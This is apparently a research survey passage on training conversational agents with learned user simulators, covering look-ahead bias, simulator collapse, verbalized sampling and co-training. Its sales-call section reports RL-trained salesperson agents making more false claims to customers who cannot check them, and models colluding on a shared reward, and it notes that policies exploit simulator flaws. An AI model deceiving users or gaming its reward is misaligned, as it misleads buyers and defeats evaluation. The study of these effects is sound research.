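Developers often want to choose which users a learned simulator plays. Commonly, a language model reads each complete conversation and labels the user, for example as "easily frustrated". The simulator then learns to write the user's messages given the label, so a developer can ask for as many easily frustrated users as needed.

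The label describes how the conversation turned out, which depends partly on the assistant. A user labeled as frustrated may have become so because the old assistant gave useless answers. A simulator trained with that label learns to produce angry messages when given it, even if a new assistant answers perfectly. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) calls this look-ahead bias, because information about the end of the conversation affects messages at the beginning.

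They illustrate it with a shop assistant that can recommend one of two products. Customers buy the better one 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. Now train a simulator with the labels "buys" and "doesn't buy", and give half the simulated customers each label. A new assistant that always recommends the better product would sell to 80% of real customers but only 50% of simulated ones, because the label has already settled the outcome. For a conversation that ends in a purchase, the simulated probability is too low by the factor

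$$\frac{P(\text{buys} \mid \text{request})}{P(\text{buys} \mid \text{request, better product})} = \frac{0.5}{0.8} = 0.625$$

where both probabilities come from the old assistant's logs. In a longer conversation, there is one such factor for each turn, and they multiply.

The effect on training would be worse than a wrong estimate. If all the simulated customers in a group have the label "buys", they buy whatever the assistant recommends. Every conversation then gets the same reward, so GRPO's advantages are all zero and the policy never learns that one product is better.

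Hand-written personas avoid this bias if they describe only what was true before the conversation began, such as a customer's patience or knowledge. But an instruction to get angry in the third message has the same problem as the label. Suh and colleagues' learned simulator may have a mild form of it, since a language model wrote each user's goal after reading the whole conversation. If ChatGPT wrote a long poem and the user asked for a shorter one, the model might list a short poem as the user's goal. The simulated user might then ask a new assistant to shorten a poem that is already short enough.

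Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three remedies. A developer can use only labels that were fixed before the conversation began. The simulator can write down the user's current mood before each message, based only on the conversation so far. Or the simulator can receive a description of the assistant it is talking to, so that its predictions don't rely on the old assistant's behavior.

On WildChat, the mood-based simulator improved on one trained with summaries of whole conversations, but it still wrote highly detailed requests too often. It wrote them in 21.1% of cases, compared with 24.5% for the summary-based simulator and 11.5% for real users. A learned simulator with no labels came closest to real users, at 11.3%, so having control over which users appear still made the simulation somewhat less realistic.

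Role-played models followed their descriptions too closely. A judge scored how well users' messages matched their profiles, giving real users 0.72 out of 1 and the models role-playing them 0.90. People don't always act in character, so a simulated user that never departs from its persona is less varied than the person it was based on.

### When the policy changes

A learned simulator can only imitate how people reacted to the assistants in its training data. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, conversations reach situations that no user in the logs faced, and the simulator has to extrapolate. Suh and colleagues warn that the policy may then learn to exploit those extrapolations.

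Tennenholtz and colleagues trained simulators on people's conversations with nine shopping assistants and tested them with four others. One of the new assistants was extremely terse. Real people wrote 11.7 words per message to it, and 11.9% of them showed negative feelings. A simulator trained with labels for whole conversations wrote 25.4 words per message, and 26.8% of its users showed negative feelings. When the simulator tracked the user's mood and also received a description of the assistant, the figures were 11.8 words and 12.2%.

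The errors grew as conversations got longer. For the total number of words a user wrote, the label-based simulator's variance was 1.8 times the human variance in two-turn conversations and 4.9 times in five-turn ones. With both remedies, the variance stayed within 5% of the human variance over the same lengths. These tests measured how closely the simulators matched people. No policy was trained with them, so the benefit for training is still a prediction. The new assistants also differed from the old ones mainly in style, whereas reinforcement learning could produce behavior that is harder to describe.

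Suh and colleagues suggest starting practice from the middle of real conversations and having the simulator write only the next few messages. Tang and colleagues had also used short branches to limit their simulators' mistakes. But a clarifying question takes up a turn before it helps, so a policy that practises only one or two turns ahead may learn not to ask. The alternative is to periodically collect new conversations between people and the changed policy, and retrain the simulator on them. This keeps the simulated users up to date, but it requires human data that simulation was supposed to save.

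## Simulated users that learn alongside the policy

Reinforcement learning can also update simulated users together with the policy, so that they change during training without new human data. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to counter a problem it calls simulator collapse. A language model playing a user tends to give much the same reply every time. The policy learns whatever works against that reply, and then does poorly with other simulators and with people.

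### From a typical reply to a narrow policy

In a hypothetical example, an agent asks people to donate to a charity, and everyone first raises one of three objections. The agent can learn one of two approaches. Suggesting a gift of ten cents persuades 90% of the people who say they can't afford to give, but only 10% of the others. Asking about the objection and answering it persuades 60% of the people with each objection.

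| | Real people | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Can't afford it | 40% | 70% |
| Doubts the charity | 35% | 27% |
| Thinks governments should pay | 25% | 3% |
| Donations after suggesting ten cents | 42% | 66% |
| Donations after asking about the objection | 60% | 60% |

Reinforcement learning favours the ten-cent approach, which succeeds 66% of the time in training but only 42% with people. The agent would have learned the better approach if the typical objection had made up less than 62.5% of the simulated replies. The problem gets worse during training, because an agent that nearly always suggests ten cents rarely tries anything else. Yu and colleagues found that training with a single simulator made policies less varied.

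Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, express the loss as a covariance. Let $R(\tau)$ be the reward for conversation $\tau$, and let $w(\tau)$ be how many times as likely that conversation is with real users as with the simulator. Then

$$J_{\text{real}} = J_{\text{train}} - \mathrm{Cov}\big(R(\tau),\; 1 - w(\tau)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the policy earns most of its reward in conversations that are rarer in reality than in training. In the example, $w$ is about 0.57 for conversations about money, where the agent does well, and almost 10 for conversations about governments, where it does badly. The covariance is 24 percentage points, equal to the gap between 66% and 42%.

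This is an exact identity, so a developer can use it to explain a loss, but not to predict one without knowing how real users reply. It also holds only if the simulator can produce every reply that real users give. The paper states this condition in reverse, but a reply that never occurs in simulation can't affect an average over simulated conversations. Such replies belong to the uncovered share $e$ in the earlier bound.

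A policy doesn't always do best with its own simulator. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes two copies of a small agent trained on τ²-bench's shop tasks, one with gpt-oss-20b as the customer and the other with gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each copy beat the other with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the pattern was gone. Each score came from 34 tasks tried three times, so the leads are only about four and nine conversations and could be due to chance. The two simulators are also closely related and may share typical replies. If they do, testing with either one couldn't reveal that a policy had adapted to those replies.

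### Why language models give typical replies

A language model that has only learned to predict text can produce a wide range of replies. Developers then usually train it to give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that this training causes much of the mode collapse, because people prefer familiar wording even when it is no better.

To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the more typical answer got a higher rating for helpfulness. They measured typicality by how probable the answer was under a model without preference training. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that model, they describe the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

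$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Their estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which model measured typicality, and both were clearly above zero.

Preference training also has a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. The policy that maximizes the reward minus this penalty is

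$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent $\gamma$ changes their relative shares. If the original model had learned the real shares of the three objections, 40%, 35% and 25%, then $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$ would give $\gamma = 7$. Raising the shares to the seventh power and rescaling them gives 70%, 27% and 3%, which are the simulated user's shares in the table. These values are illustrative. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), which doesn't give the exponent for a whole reply.

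User simulation is especially vulnerable to this effect because a customer can reply to an offer in many equally plausible ways. These replies have the same $r_{\text{true}}$, so the bias determines which one scores highest. The effect is weaker in mathematics, where a problem usually has one right answer and $r_{\text{true}}$ determines the outcome.

### Drawing from several possible replies

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* needs no training, only a prompt that asks for several replies with their probabilities instead of one reply. When the researchers asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, they got the same joke each time, but asking once for five jokes with their probabilities produced five different ones. Their explanation is that the most typical answer to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most typical answer to a request for a distribution is a varied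 list. In creative writing, the method made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did.

To simulate a user, the model writes perhaps five possible replies, and the program continues the conversation with one drawn according to the stated probabilities. If the probabilities in the donation example matched the real shares, the ten-cent approach would score only 42% in training, and the agent would learn to ask about objections instead.

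Asking the model to state probabilities may add little variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts by how many of the possible answers to simple questions they produced. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to one prompt raised coverage from 76.3% to 77.6%, and adding them to another lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from asking for many answers at once. A simulator still needs probabilities to select a reply, since choosing evenly from a varied list would make rare replies too common.

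Varied replies also don't guarantee varied users. If the program draws each message separately, a customer can be terse in one message and chatty in the next, and no customer is terse throughout. Zhao and colleagues' entropy bonus for cooks had the same weakness. The model sees the earlier conversation when it writes the possible replies, which should keep it from contradicting itself too badly. But *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* reports that language models drift from their assigned personas even without this method. In that work, rewarding simulated patients, students and chat partners for staying consistent reduced inconsistency by over 55%. Another way to combine variety with consistency would be to give each simulated user a fixed persona and draw only the details of the replies.

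### Training the simulators as well

Yu and colleagues' other remedy, co-training, updates a population of simulators together with the policy, so that the policy can't rely on a trick that works with only one of them. They tested both remedies on the donation task, τ²-bench and CooperBench, a test of how well coding agents work together. Compared with training on a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9% and co-training by up to 14%. A study with people found a similar gain.

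These are the largest gains, so typical ones were smaller, and the two maximums may come from different benchmarks. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the gains are in percentage points or relative. If a policy succeeds half the time, a 14% gain would raise its success rate to 64% in the first case and 57% in the second.

Co-training requires a reward for the simulated users. A simulated user rewarded when the policy fails can learn to refuse everything, as adversarial partners did in Overcooked. If it is rewarded when the policy succeeds, the two can develop private conventions, as copies of the same agent do in self-play. Wang and colleagues tested rewarding the simulated user for realism instead.

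### A car salesperson and a customer

Their agent phones people who have shown interest in a car online and asks to add them on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, for a follow-up. The salesperson's reward depends mostly on whether the customer agrees. The customer's reward comes from another language model, which judges how realistic and rational the customer's behavior is. Each model learns only from its own messages and its own reward. Wang and colleagues also took several steps to keep training stable and the customer lifelike:

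- Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned both models using about 50,000 transcripts of real sales calls.
- A penalty discourages each model from moving far from this starting point.
- The customer gets half as many updates as the salesperson, each with a tenth of the learning rate.
- In 20% of the practice rounds, the salesperson talks to an older version of the customer. In another 10%, the customer talks to an older salesperson.

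When they removed the older versions and the slower updates together, the salesperson's messages deteriorated into repetitive templates after about 25 rounds.

For the test, GPT-5.5 played 500 new customers, and each salesperson called every one of them three times. The average per call follows from the paper's figures for at least one, at least two and all three successes. All numbers are per cent:

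| Salesperson's training | At least one success in three calls | Average per call | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real calls only | 62.8 | 29.9 | 2.5 |
| With a frozen customer fine-tuned on real calls | 78.8 | 42.9 | 13.5 |
| With DeepSeek V4 Pro as a frozen customer | 84.6 | 52.9 | 9.9 |
| With three frozen customers | 64.2 | 31.5 | 8.5 |
| With a customer that also learned | 89.6 | 58.9 | 8.5 |

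The second and last rows are the best comparison because both customers began as the same model. Letting the customer learn raised the success rate per call by 16 points. The salesperson trained with the learning customer led the DeepSeek-trained salesperson by 6 points.

Reinforcement learning also made every salesperson in the table make more false claims. With smaller models, the rate of false claims was 10.3% before reinforcement learning, 9.7% after training with a frozen customer fine-tuned on real calls, and 28.6% after co-training. The simulated customers cannot look up a car's details, so a salesperson can succeed with a made-up claim that a real buyer would later discover was false.

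Rewarding the salesperson and customer models for the same outcome led them to collude. They learned patterns that raised their shared reward without making the salesperson better at selling to other customers. Only 38.0% of the test customers agreed in at least one call, down from 62.8% before reinforcement learning.

### Three frozen customers did worse than one

The fourth row of the table is some evidence against the idea that variety helps. Here the salesperson practiced with three frozen customers, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen-3.5-122B, with one chosen at random for each task. It ended up barely better than before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues suspect that what it learned from two of the customers interfered with what it learned from DeepSeek. They conclude that a customer that changes gradually is more useful than a fixed mixture.

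That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Wang and colleagues report no salesperson trained with GLM-5.2 alone or Qwen-3.5-122B alone, so one of these models may be a poor simulator to train with. Using three customers also leaves less practice with each, and Zhang and colleagues' persuasion planner showed a benefit from training with forty users only after about 500 conversations. Liu and colleagues' restaurant policy did benefit from several frozen simulators, but their method adjusted how often the policy trained with each one, whereas Wang and colleagues chose among them at random.

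Yu and colleagues' co-training method uses several simulators and also lets them learn, so comparing it with one frozen simulator can't show which change helped. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that letting simulators learn may matter more than using several of them, at least in sales calls.

They found a similar advantage in a bargaining game, in which two players divide books, hats and balls that they value differently. If they can't agree, both get nothing. One co-trained player reached agreement with DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98.4% of games, compared with 86.4% for a player that had practised with DeepSeek itself. The co-trained player kept slightly less per deal but gained more overall because it made more deals.

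The DeepSeek-trained player reached agreement with a copy of itself in only 46.2% of games, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. But it reached agreement with GLM-5.2, which it had not encountered in training, in 88.4% of games, slightly more often than with its own training partner. The low rate with its copy may therefore only mean that two equally uncompromising players have trouble agreeing. The co-trained players also developed habits specific to each other, reaching agreement in 97.4% of games together but in only about 71% with their own copies.

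### When simulated users drift away from people

A simulated user that keeps learning can become less like a person with every update. The realism reward in the sales experiment is meant to prevent this, and the simulated customer's realism score rose from an early low of 0.63 to about 0.85. But training would raise the score whether the customer became more lifelike or only better at satisfying the judge, and no one compared the later customers' messages with the recorded calls to see which had happened.

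One result suggests that the customer may have drifted. During training, Wang and colleagues repeatedly tested the salesperson with the original customer, which had been fine-tuned on real calls. The salesperson's success rate rose at first and then fell. They see this as evidence that the salesperson was adapting to a changing customer instead of memorising a fixed one. It could also mean that the salesperson was adapting to a customer that had moved away from the real calls, the only human data in the experiment.

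The good results with customers played by GPT-5.5 don't rule this out, since those customers were simulated too. They followed fixed rules, such as lowering their willingness by 0.12 whenever the salesperson asked for their contact again after a clear refusal. Two human annotators checked 200 of the calls, but only for whether the customer had really agreed, not for whether real customers would behave that way. No real customers took part.

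A developer could watch for drift by periodically measuring the distance between simulated and recorded users during training. Mehri and colleagues measure this distance for finished simulators. It would also help to test the policy with a simulator that was trained on human conversations and is not used to train the policy, and to investigate whenever the policy's score with it starts to fall.

### Keeping the simulator tied to human conversations

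*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* shows why small errors in a simulator matter more in long conversations. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between how real and simulated users reply at turn $i$, summed over all possible replies and averaged over the policy's conversations with real users. If a conversation has $H$ turns and each earns at most $R_{\max}$, then

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

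An error in the first turn has the largest weight because it can affect every later turn. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta_i = 0.1$ for every $i$, the gap is at most 1.5 out of a possible 5 in a five-turn conversation, and 5.5 out of a possible 10 in a ten-turn one.

The bound applies to one fixed policy, but training changes the policy, which is an argument for correcting the simulator repeatedly. The paper's method instead fine-tunes the simulator once and then freezes it. In the fine-tuning conversations, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in place of a person.

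Even so, fine-tuning the simulator made a large difference in one task, in which a small assistant helped simulated users edit documents and was scored on how closely the result matched a target text. The assistant scored 32.2 before training, 26.1 after training with an ordinary role-played user, and 34.6 after training with the fine-tuned one. Training on stored conversations without any simulated user gave 33.8, and the gap between that and 34.6 is well within the variation between runs. In mathematics, the score was 91.5% with the fine-tuned simulator and 89.3% with the role-played one, a difference that could also be chance. The experiment shows that training with a bad simulator can be worse than training without one, but it can't show what calibration on real people would add.

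*DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) corrects a simulator repeatedly by training it against a second model, which learns to distinguish the simulator's conversations from real ones. Both models improve over several rounds. In co-training, such a detector could replace the fixed judge of realism. A simulated customer that found a way to fool the detector would lose that advantage at the next update, provided the developer kept enough real conversations to retrain the detector.

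A simulator that has learned from many people may not need to change. Suh and colleagues' assistant and the agent trained with *MIMESIS* each trained with a single frozen, learned simulator, and both outperformed counterparts trained with role-playing simulators, with every simulated user tested. *MIMESIS* also turns the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching for the agent after a conversation, which brought further gains. The weakness that Yu and colleagues describe comes from narrow replies, so freezing a simulator is harmful mainly when its replies are already narrow.

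In the sales experiment, though, the salesperson trained against the frozen customer that had learned from real calls scored 42.9% per call, while the one trained against DeepSeek scored 52.9%. With smaller salesperson models, the frozen customer gave the better result, 15.1% against 9.1%. GPT-5.5 played the customer in both tests, which may have favoured the salespeople trained against DeepSeek, another model playing a role. Calls to real customers would show whether the co-trained salesperson's lead over both of the others also holds with people.
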